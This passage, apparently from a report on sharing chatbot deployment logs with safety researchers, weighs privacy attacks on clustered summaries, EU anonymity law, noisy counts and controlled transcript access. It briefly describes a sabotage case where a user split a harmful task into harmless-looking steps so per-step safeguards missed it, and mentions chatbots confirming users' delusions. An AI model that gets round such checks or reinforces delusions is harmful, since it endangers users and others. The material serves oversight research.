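Anthropic's main response to the Imperial finding is to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. A tool would then need an extremely large number of users before anyone could recognise it in a description.

A larger minimum cluster size would also make planted conversations less effective. Clio's summarising model reads only 50 answers per cluster, so in a cluster of 50 it always reads the target's. If the minimum were 500, an intruder could plant 499 conversations, but the model would have only a 10% chance of reading the target's answer.

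Anthropic has not said how high the new minimum will be. The table shows how common a harm must be to reach different minimums on average, if each case comes from a different user and all of them end up in the same cluster:

| Minimum users per cluster | Rate needed in a log of 1,000,000 | Rate needed in a sample of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 per 100,000 | 20 per 100,000 |
| 100 | 10 per 100,000 | 40 per 100,000 |
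| 500 | 50 per 100,000 | 200 per 100,000 |

In a sample the size of those in the pilot, a minimum of 500 would probably hide every harm in the earlier table of published rates. The highest rate in that table is 150 per 100,000. In the example log, even a minimum of 100 removes the pattern of sixty, and the surviving share falls from 60% to 0%. The holder would need about 1.95 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least 100 cases of a pattern that common, and about 9 million to have the same chance of including at least 500.

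Anthropic also plans to change how the model writes descriptions so that they repeat distinctive wording less often. This addresses what the Imperial team found and doesn't remove any clusters. A holder who wants researchers to find rare harms should try this first, repeat the attacks, and raise the minimum only if they still succeed.

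## Judge the release against data protection law

A release that withstands these attacks must still meet a legal standard. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a company can give an anonymous table to anyone. If the table isn't anonymous, the company needs a legal basis for sharing it and the researchers need one for using it. Mistakes can lead to large fines, and Hennis reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (2026) that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over supposedly anonymous data.

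### The European test for anonymity

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, adopted a draft test for anonymity on 7 July 2026. Anthropic followed this test in its pilot. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) sets out the test and was open for comment until 30 October. No final version had appeared by early December, so details may still change.

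Under the draft, a person is identifiable, even without a name, if someone can distinguish them from others and so treat them differently. The chance of identifying someone can be above zero, but it must be "insignificant in reality", given the means that people are reasonably likely to use. A holder can weigh the time, money and work an attack would need against what the attacker would gain. Anthropic's argument that planting conversations takes too much effort for the likely gain fits this test. The EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and can change. It also expects AI agents to make attacks faster and cheaper.

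A holder can apply the test in two ways. In the contextual approach, the holder lists everyone who might obtain the data and works out what each of them could realistically do. In the simplified approach, the holder ignores these differences and checks whether re-identification is possible at all. A holder using the contextual approach may overlook someone and wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous. The simplified approach is safer, though it can lead the holder to treat anonymous data as personal. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) describes it as the more defensible starting point for sensitive information, which would include most deployment logs. If the holder finds a weakness with the simplified approach, they can switch to the contextual approach and check whether any real recipient could exploit it.

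Both approaches use three criteria, called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meet all three count as anonymous. If the data fail one, the holder must investigate further but may still conclude that they are anonymous.

### No Record Isolation

Under this criterion, no combination of values in the data may belong to only one person. If the holder averages every column over groups of at least ten users, each row appears at least ten times, so the table passes.

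If the holder averages only the quasi-identifiers, the unchanged columns can still make a row unique. For example, if ten users share the same averaged country, hour and message count, but only one had a harmful conversation, that user's row is the only one that combines those values with a harm label of 1. All ten one-off cases in the example log would have unique rows for this reason. With t = 0.1, so would all 100 harmful conversations, because no group of ten may contain more than one of them. Averaging the label as well makes all ten rows identical, which solves the formal problem but hides no more information.

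Exact scores isolate far more rows than a yes/no label. If each row had two exact scores, each equally likely to take any of 100 values, more than 99.9% of rows would be unique within their group of ten. Real scores mostly cluster at the low end, so more ordinary rows would match each other, but extreme rows would still stand out.

The EDPB defines a record as all the values known to relate to one person, even if they fill several rows. A table with one row per conversation can therefore fail if it includes a user code. Someone with five conversations in five different groups would almost certainly have a unique combination of groups.

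Uniqueness alone does not make data personal. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes one of the draft's examples, a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but the survey can still be anonymous if nothing in it leads to a particular person. The log's holder therefore has to ask who could use a unique row to identify someone. A manager who knows only an employee's country and hours still has ten candidate rows, but one who also knows that the employee had an alarming conversation can pick out the right row and read every other exact value in it.

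### No Linkage

A release fails this criterion if someone can match one of its records, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset. In an example that PPC Land recounts, a board game shop removes its customers' names, but someone can still match their purchases to the collections they list on a public website.

If the holder averages all quasi-identifiers together with k = 10, an intruder has at most a 10% chance of picking the right record, which is not a high likelihood. Averaging them separately can fail badly, as shown by the attack that matched 99% of census records at k = 50. An exact timestamp is also dangerous, because an employer's network records may contain the same time. A classifier's risk score is less dangerous, because it normally exists only in the company's own log. The EDPB warns that it is hard to tell whether inaccuracies in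 the data are large enough to prevent linkage, so the holder should test this with an actual attack.

### No Inference

An inference breaks this criterion only if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the released data rather than general knowledge. In the draft's example, a bank learns from old, anonymised loan records which kinds of customer tend to default, then applies this to a new applicant. The old records can still be anonymous, because the applicant was never in them. Similarly, researchers could learn from a log that delusions are more common in long conversations without breaking this criterion.

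However, groups whose members all share a confidential value are a problem. Another example in the draft is a table that counts diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows these three facts about a patient, and that the patient is in the data, may be able to infer the diagnosis. The six groups of ten in which every user had a delusional conversation have the same weakness.

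To check whether an inference depends on a person's data, the EDPB suggests producing the release with and without that person and comparing what the two versions reveal. Differential privacy uses a similar comparison. Removing a one-off case changes its group's average label from 0.1 to 0. But if the holder replaces one of the sixty delusion cases with a harmless conversation, that group's average is still 0.9. A holder might argue that any inference about the missing person comes from the other nine people in the group. The diagnosis example suggests that this argument would fail against an intruder who knows the person is in the data, because that intruder can be certain of the person's label only when all ten have it.

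It therefore matters whether an intruder can know who is in the data. If the holder releases the full log for March, everyone who used the product that month is in it. Releasing a 25% sample instead would leave an intruder unsure whether a particular user was included, but it would also make small patterns harder to detect.

An inference also has to be reliable enough for someone to act on. The EDPB describes an attack that fails this test because it correctly infers one employee's salary but the attacker can't tell which employee it got right. There is no fixed percentage for reliability, so the holder has to use judgement. The table gives a plausible reading for the example log under the simplified approach. It assumes that the holder averages the quasi-identifiers together with k = 10, keeps each pattern together, and releases no other column except the harm label.

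| | Pattern of sixty | Patterns of five | One-off cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations in the group | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No Record Isolation, exact labels | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| No Record Isolation, averaged labels | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No Linkage | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No Inference | Fail | Doubtful | Probably pass |

The patterns of five are doubtful because an employer might well treat someone differently if there were a 50% chance that they had had a harmful conversation. If the chance were 10%, nine out of ten such suspicions would be wrong.

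### One exposed person affects the whole table

The EDPB says outliers are especially easy to recover from totals and averages. In its example, a company pays its six engineers €550,000 in total, and an internal report shows that five of them earn €480,000 between them, so the sixth must earn €70,000. Averages in a log allow the same subtraction if all but one member of a group pool their values.

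This affects everyone else in the table too. Under paragraph 36 of the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the chance of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it, though they don't all need the same level of protection. If ten people in a table of a million remain exposed, the whole table counts as containing personal data unless the holder handles those ten separately. A low average success rate for attacks doesn't make the table anonymous, because an attack that works on only one person still counts.

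In the example log, the holder could remove the exposed cases and store them separately under their own access rules. Removing a row can leave a group with only nine members, so the holder would then form the groups again. The resulting table could be anonymous. The holder could also publish a noisy count of the removed cases so that researchers know some are missing.

The law also protects people who never used the chatbot but appear in other people's conversations. Talus (2026), the chair of the EDPB, made a similar point about a plan to make Alphabet share anonymised search data with rival search engines. The anonymisation covers the people who typed the searches, but the GDPR still applies to information about the people they searched for. Similarly, if ten pupils complained to a chatbot about the same teacher, a summary of their conversations would meet a minimum of ten users but still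 describe the teacher.

### Why the recipient matters

The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed this on 4 September 2025 in EDPS v SRB, a case between the EU's data protection supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks. According to PPC Land, the board had passed comments from Banco Popular shareholders to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The court held that such data might not be personal for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the writers.

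However, the court held that the agency had to tell the shareholders who would receive their comments. That duty depends on whether the data were personal for the agency when it collected them. By the same reasoning, an AI company has to tell users that it shares their data with researchers, even if the researchers can't identify anyone.

Whether data are personal for a recipient depends partly on how independent the recipient is from the sender. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends extracts from patient records to a research institute. If the institute decides for itself what to study and how, its own ability to identify patients determines whether the data are personal for it. But if a retailer hires an agency to analyse customer records on its behalf, the data are personal for the agency whenever they are personal for the retailer. An auditor working for an AI company is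 like the agency. The company holds the original log, so a table that is anonymous for a university may be personal data for the auditor. The audit can still proceed, but the auditor has legal duties as a processor, the GDPR's term for someone who handles personal data on another's behalf. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, points out that many AI evaluation services and secure research environments may face the same problem.

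Restricting who receives the data can change whether it counts as anonymous. The EDPB describes an institute that keeps a table of patient data under strong security. The institute assumes the table might leak one day, but considers it extremely unlikely that a leak would reach anyone who knows a particular patient is in it. The same reasoning could exclude most colleagues and partners when assessing a deployment log. The groups of ten delusion cases could then be anonymous for the institute holding them, although they fail the simplified test. The argument is weaker for the full log of a popular chatbot, because the researchers will know people who use it.

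It also fails if the data are likely to be passed on. If an institute might give the table to someone who could identify people in it, the table can become personal data for the institute too. Researchers who plan to publish their data with a paper should tell the holder beforehand. For a public release, the holder has to consider anyone who might read it, including investigative journalists.

A contract that forbids re-identification doesn't by itself make data anonymous. The EDPB accepts that people generally obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't, but it doesn't treat a contract as equivalent to a legal prohibition. The parties can change or ignore a contract, so it can only support technical measures, such as preventing downloads. *Anonymisation After SRB* agrees that contracts can't make data anonymous, but argues that the EDPB's draft gives too little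 weight to combinations of contracts, access controls, logging and audits. If such controls don't count legally, a data holder has more reason to blur or delete unusual cases, including the rare harmful ones.

The rule on passing data along could also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under one clause, data would not become personal for a holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. The EDPB objects that this contradicts the court's ruling. Negotiations had not started as of late November 2026.

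### British and American tests

The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone. The intruder is reasonably competent, has access to the internet and public records, and is willing to make enquiries, but has no special hacking skills and won't commit a crime. The basic test assumes the intruder has no prior knowledge of the people in the data. Like Anthropic's similar threat model, it therefore doesn't cover a colleague who already knows the target's habits, which is a gap when the release is a table of averaged records.

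The United States has no single legal test for whether data is de-identified. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) compares two of the main US rules with the European approach. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, allows data to be de-identified in two ways. The holder can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, IP addresses and all dates except the year, as long as it doesn't know of a way to identify someone from what remains. Or an expert can certify that the risk of identifying someone is very small. HIPAA mainly covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so most general chatbots fall outside it. Its list also suits tables better than conversations, because the last item is any other unique identifying characteristic, and finding those in free text takes most of the effort.

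California's consumer privacy law, the CCPA, treats data as de-identified if nobody could reasonably link them to a particular consumer or use them to infer information about one. The definition also requires the company to promise publicly not to re-identify anyone and to bind recipients to the law's requirements by contract, whereas the EDPB treats contracts only as support. A company that releases one dataset worldwide should design it for the European test, then check it against the specific requirements elsewhere.

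### When researchers may receive personal data

If researchers need data that can't be anonymized, such as the transcript of the sabotage case, the GDPR may still allow the company to share it. The EDPB's April 2026 draft, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, explains the conditions.

The project must first be genuine research. The EDPB looks for six factors: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, the aim of adding to society's knowledge, and the potential to contribute something new. A project that meets all six counts as research; otherwise, the people running it have to justify calling it research. Company projects can qualify, such as an AI start-up's study of bias in generative models that is done with a university after an ethical review and then published. A retailer's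 analysis of its customers for marketing does not qualify. The Digital Omnibus would add the GDPR's first definition of scientific research, as Wyber explains in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026).

Users gave the company their data in order to use a chatbot, but the law presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose. This also applies when the company passes the data to outside researchers. Both sides still need a legal basis. The most likely one is legitimate interest, which has three conditions under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), now final:

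- The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real. Research can qualify, whether or not it is commercial.
- The researchers must need the personal data. If less intrusive means would work just as well, they can't use this basis. A noisy count is enough to estimate how common a harm is, so that question doesn't justify sharing transcripts. Finding out what happened in a one-off case may.
- The users' interests and rights must not outweigh the research. Genuine research carries significant weight here, but so does what users could reasonably expect.

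Processing special categories of data, such as health, sexual orientation and religion, requires more than a legitimate interest. The EDPB includes in these categories sensitive facts that someone could infer from the data, so a label for delusions or suicidal thoughts may well count as health data. If the holder can't separate the sensitive data in a dataset from the ordinary data, the stricter rules apply to all of it. Cases involving fraud or sabotage may also fall under separate limits on data about criminal offences.

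To share health data, the company and the researchers usually need either the explicit consent of the people concerned or a European or national law that permits the research. Consent can cover a broad area of research, and users who donate their own logs, as some did for the study of delusional spirals, can give it directly. But the EDPB advises against relying on consent from people whose condition severely affects their capacity to give it. Users in the most serious cases may therefore be unable to give valid consent, which makes national research laws especially important. These laws differ between countries, so the company needs local legal advice before promising researchers any transcripts.

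Researchers should receive data that are no more identifiable than their question requires, even when there is a legal basis for sharing more. Large-scale use of sensitive data also calls for a formal risk assessment. As an example of good practice, the EDPB describes a public agency that holds pupils' school records. Approved researchers can view coded records remotely but can download only aggregated results, and they need ethical approval for anything about health.

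## Give the rare cases a separate route

A release of the example log that passes the legal tests leaves out much of what safety researchers want. At k = 10, the patterns of five and the one-off cases are blurred or removed, and with t = 0.1 the pattern of sixty disappears as well. The holder can recover some of this by other routes:

| Route | Gain | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count harms before grouping | Accurate totals for known harms | Uses up part of the privacy budget | The classifier is wrong |
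| Group harmful cases only with each other | No harmless records dilute them | Everyone in a group has the same label | Unrelated harms share an average |
| Pool more data | Small patterns reach k | Processing, or years of waiting | Models and definitions differ |
| Lower k for harmful cases | Patterns of five get their own groups | Less protection for the people most exposed | One-off cases are still lost |
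| Rewrite or re-create cases | Researchers learn how an incident happened | Staff time | Nobody outside can check the result |
| Ask users to donate conversations | Complete transcripts | Recruiting and informing donors | Donors are not typical |
| Controlled access | Complete transcripts of any case | Secure systems, vetting and output checks | The company controls what researchers may publish |

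### Count known harms before grouping

The easiest route is for the log's holder to count the harmful conversations in the original log before grouping, so that grouping can't affect the count, and then publish the total with random noise added.

If each user has at most one harmful conversation, the holder can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The chance that the noise exceeds x in either direction is

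e^(−εx).

At ε = 1, a true count of 100 will usually come out between 97 and 103. If one user could have ten harmful conversations, the noise would have to be ten times larger, so it is better to count affected users than conversations.

A breakdown by topic needs twice as much noise as a single total, because replacing one user's record can lower one topic's count and raise another's. Each count is then accurate to within about 6. A topic with 40 of the 100 cases would stand out, but a difference between 6 and 12 cases could easily be noise.

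Frequent updates also make each count noisier. If the holder publishes a count every month and wants the epsilons to add up to 1 over the year, each month gets an epsilon of only 1/12, and the noise grows to about 36 in either direction. At 100 cases a month, that would hide all but the largest changes.

The classifier usually causes much larger errors than the noise. In the example log, it raises 1,000 false alarms at 99.9% specificity, so noise of 3 hardly matters by comparison. The holder should therefore add the noise only after the second check on the flags. If that check confirms 90 cases and the classifier is known to catch 90%, dividing by 0.9 gives the correct total of 100 and raises the noise only to 3.3.

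### Group harmful cases only with each other

Six patterns of five conversations each and ten one-off cases make forty conversations that can't fill a group of their own kind at k = 10. If the holder groups them only with each other, they form at most four groups. Three can hold two patterns each, and the other can hold the one-off cases. This raises the surviving share from 60% to 100%.

That figure is misleading because none of the four groups consists mainly of one pattern. Suppose five conversations about stopping a medicine average 6 messages, and the other five in their group average 50. The group's average would be 28, which describes neither set. Researchers would learn only that forty more harmful conversations exist, which they could learn from a noisy count at less risk.

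The same-label problem also returns, because an intruder who can place someone in one of these groups knows that their conversation was harmful.

The holder can reduce this risk by leaving country, hour and device out of the four groups and publishing only facts about the harm, such as the model version and whether the chatbot refused at first. A manager who knows an employee's usual hours can't then match them to a group. But researchers can no longer see whom the harm affects, and the averages still mix unrelated cases.

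### Collect more data until a pattern reaches k

Some patterns have few cases only because the log is small. If a pattern occurs five times in a million conversations, the holder needs about 3.14 million conversations for a 95% chance of at least ten cases. For a 95% chance that all six patterns with five cases each reach ten, the holder needs about 3.8 million. If the minimum is 50 cases, the holder needs 12.4 million for even one such pattern.

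These numbers are small for a big company. Sharma and colleagues use a figure of 100 million conversations a day for a large chatbot, and at that rate 3.14 million arrive in about 45 minutes. Summarising them with Clio would cost around $1,500 at 2024 prices, and summarising 12.4 million would cost around $6,100. Microaggregation scales less well. Thaeter and Reischuk's algorithm ONA* would take about 13 days to process 3.14 million records unless the holder first divided them by topic.

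A small company with 100,000 conversations a month would need more than two and a half years to collect 3.14 million, by which time a warning would be too late to help the users. The company would probably also change its model several times in that period. Rates of misbehaviour can change with each version, so an average over the whole period might describe none of the models.

Companies could pool their data instead. If ten companies each have one sabotage case, a pattern is visible only in the combined data. But nobody could be sure that the cases came from ten different people, because one person may have tried every chatbot. Pooling transcripts would also mean giving users' conversations to a competitor or a shared body, which needs its own legal basis.

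Pooling counts is easier. If five companies each publish a noisy count at ε = 1, the sum is usually accurate to within about 6. Someone who uses all five services has a total ε of 5, so they have less protection than ε = 1 would give. The companies would also need a common definition and a common test for their classifiers. Companies' published figures currently count different things, so their sum would be meaningless.

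### Lower k only for harmful cases

With k = 5 for harmful conversations and k = 10 for the rest, each harmful pattern that appears in five conversations could have its own group. The share of harmful cases that survive would rise from 60% to 90%, but the ten one-off cases would not benefit.

This would put the users in those patterns at greater risk. Suppose an intruder can place all thirty of them in the right groups. By guessing within each group, the intruder would correctly match three people on average with groups of ten, and six with groups of five. The intruder also wouldn't need the right record to learn the label, because everyone in the smaller groups has it, compared with half the members of the larger ones.

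Defays and Anwar recommended the opposite for company surveys, with larger groups for the largest companies because those are easiest to recognise. A lower k for harmful cases is also hard to defend under the EDPB's draft, which requires the risk to be insignificant for every person in the table. The version with smaller groups should therefore stay in a secured environment.

### Rewrite a case, re-create it or ask for it

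Researchers can't learn what happened in a one-off case from any of these routes. The example log has only ten such cases, so authorised staff can read each one and write a description. For the sabotage case, they might explain that the user split the task into harmless-looking steps and that the safeguards checked each step separately. They would leave out the equipment, the country and the date.

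Staff should remove details rather than replace them with invented ones, which could mislead researchers about who needs protection. The holder should also test whether a language model with search can identify the user from the finished description, as it would for a real transcript.

The greater weakness is that the company would be describing its own failure. It might leave out an embarrassing detail and claim it did so for privacy, and outsiders couldn't tell whether that was true. A reviewer with access to the transcripts could check the descriptions against them to make sure nothing important is missing.

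Staff can sometimes reproduce a failure in a new conversation with an invented user and share that instead of the real conversation. If they succeed, researchers get a complete transcript without any real user's private information, and they can vary it to see what caused the problem. This works only while the faulty model is still available, and some failures are hard to reproduce because they depend on weeks of earlier conversation. In the sabotage case, a working example could also teach others how to do it.

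A language model could write synthetic cases in larger numbers, but models tend to avoid writing about harmful subjects. Synthetic cases are useful for testing a classifier or training researchers, but they can't show how often a harm occurs, because whoever generates them chooses how many there are.

Donated conversations are real and complete, and Moore and colleagues collected enough of them to follow a delusion across conversations. But people donate after they or their families have recognised the harm. Someone who still believes the chatbot won't volunteer, and neither will someone who used it to plan a crime. Donations also come without a total number of users, so researchers can't calculate a rate from them.

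A company could invite the affected users to donate their conversations. If 1% agreed, the company would have only a 45% chance of getting at least one conversation from a pattern of sixty users. If 10% agreed, it would get six on average. In the example log, the invitation could do harm, because these sixty users believe that people are spying on them, and a message from the company about their private conversations would seem to prove it.

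### Let researchers read transcripts under controlled access

Statistical offices and health services have long let approved researchers use records that are too detailed to publish. Britain's Office for National Statistics developed a checklist for this, the Five Safes. It covers whether the project is appropriate, the researchers can be trusted, the setting prevents misuse, the data contain no more detail than necessary, and the results are safe to publish.

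Some systems let researchers analyze records without seeing them. On OpenSAFELY, a British platform for studying GP records, researchers write their analysis using dummy data, and the platform runs it on the real records. Researchers could study rates and contexts in a deployment log the same way. To understand an incident, they would have to read its record, which calls for something closer to the remote viewing in the EDPB's example of school records.

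For the example log, the holder could give two or three vetted researchers remote access to the 100 confirmed conversations, with names removed and copying disabled. At 15 minutes per transcript, reading all 100 would take 25 hours. If the holder used a classifier with 99% specificity and skipped the second check on the labels, the researchers would have about 2,500 hours of reading, nearly all of it harmless private conversations.

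Checking what leaves the environment is harder for text than for statistics. A common rule for tables withholds any count based on fewer than ten people. A paragraph about the sabotage case is based on one person, so the rule would always block it. Instead, a checker has to ask whether readers need each detail to understand the failure and whether it could help someone find the user.

### A legal right to data in Europe

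All these arrangements depend on the company's goodwill, unless the law requires access. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, including those to public health, minors or mental well-being. A national authority must approve the researchers, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*, an article on the detailed rules adopted in July 2025.

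The Digital Services Act now covers one chatbot, ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. The additional duties apply from January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many chats don't use search. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one. If regulators reject that argument, researchers could probably request data on how ChatGPT selects sources for health questions, but perhaps not the conversations in which it confirmed a user's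 delusion.

Article 40(12) also covers unvetted researchers, but only for data that anyone can see on the service, which excludes private conversations.

A clear right to data can still be hard to use. DW's *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations* (2025) reports the Commission's preliminary finding in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok may have made it difficult for researchers to get even public data. The act also lets a company ask for changes to a request if sharing the data would endanger its security or trade secrets, or if it doesn't have the data. A company that deletes conversations quickly would have little to hand over.

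### METR's access at Anthropic

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is probably the closest any outside group has publicly come to working inside an AI company. METR had taken part in the 2026 pilot without seeing any conversations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

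The first major result was METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, not a finding about harm to users. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI usage.

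It is unclear whether the six can read users' conversations, which EconoTimes does not mention. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can require METR to redact certain kinds of information, including customer data, from its publications. This suggests that the team might come across such data, but it doesn't show that anyone has given them the logs. The arrangement is therefore not proof that outsiders can already study harmful Claude conversations in full.

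It does show that a company can give outsiders far more than a table of averages. A team with this kind of access could read the ten one-off cases, check the holder's descriptions of them, and measure how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

### Automated detection and human reviewers at OpenAI

OpenAI has chosen not to let people read some of its customers' conversations. Businesses that use its models through an API can qualify for zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the replies. OpenAI currently runs safety checks on each of these customers' interactions separately, so it can miss harm that builds up over several.

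OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a system meant to close this gap. The conversations stay on the customer's own servers, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI planned to begin introducing the system in September, along with a technical paper.

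The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes an example from an OpenAI briefing. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in another conversation asks about remote access and which security tools would detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they suggest an attack.

The system could give researchers counts of alerts by category, but no way to get from an alert to the transcript. It can also detect only what its automated systems recognise. OpenAI's staff can't read the flagged conversations, so they can't do the second check that rare harms require, and only the customers could find out if most alerts were false.

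Customers may choose to share conversations with OpenAI, for instance to appeal a decision. But customers who appeal presumably think the alert was wrong, so their conversations would be a poor sample for estimating how often alerts are right.

Anthropic made the opposite trade-off. It requires business customers who use its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days, because it considers this essential for catching attacks spread over several requests. The evidence stays available during that time, but customers lose the protection of having nothing stored.

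Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans. For those chats, OpenAI takes nearly the opposite approach by paying hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate the chatbot's replies, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, which is based on an investigation by 404 Media. The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the user may live.

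A model called Privacy Filter first removes personal information. OpenAI acknowledges that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and may remove too little when context is limited. This is a particular problem for one-off cases, where the uncommon details identify the person.

The contractors' work makes it harder to argue that privacy rules out letting researchers read conversations at all. But contractors rate replies under OpenAI's instructions, while safety researchers would look for the most sensitive conversations and want to publish what they find.

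### Independence, cost and consent

Critics can object that researchers who work inside a company are not independent of it. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it decides whether a passage falls into a category it may redact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from helping its competitors. In a study of user harm, the company could redact a description of a harmful conversation as customer data.

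METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and say how much its conclusions depended on it, so readers know that something is missing, although they can't judge it for themselves. METR also took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners answer to a public authority. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. For user logs, an outside privacy board could decide on redactions, so that a company wouldn't be judging evidence against itself.

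Controlled access also costs much more than publishing a table, because someone has to vet researchers, maintain the secure system and check every result. Each outside organisation is also another target for attackers. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and that in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they accessed no sensitive information. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's policy, which sorts information into six levels and restricts the most sensitive to the researchers directly involved. Keeping the transcripts on the company's own systems removes part of this risk. The holder can also limit the cost by using counts and averages wherever they are enough, and opening transcripts only for cases that nothing else can explain.

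Consent is the hardest objection to answer. Someone who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts did not expect a researcher to read them, even a carefully vetted one. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer, and it pointed to a help page only after the story appeared. A company that plans to give researchers access to conversations should say so clearly before it collects them.

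A company could also let users opt out, but this would make rare harms harder to find. If a fifth of users opted out at random, the pattern of 60 would shrink to 48 on average, just below a minimum cluster size of 50. People with something to hide would also be more likely to opt out. The company could reasonably exclude those users' transcripts from outside reading but still include them in the noisy counts, as long as it tells them.
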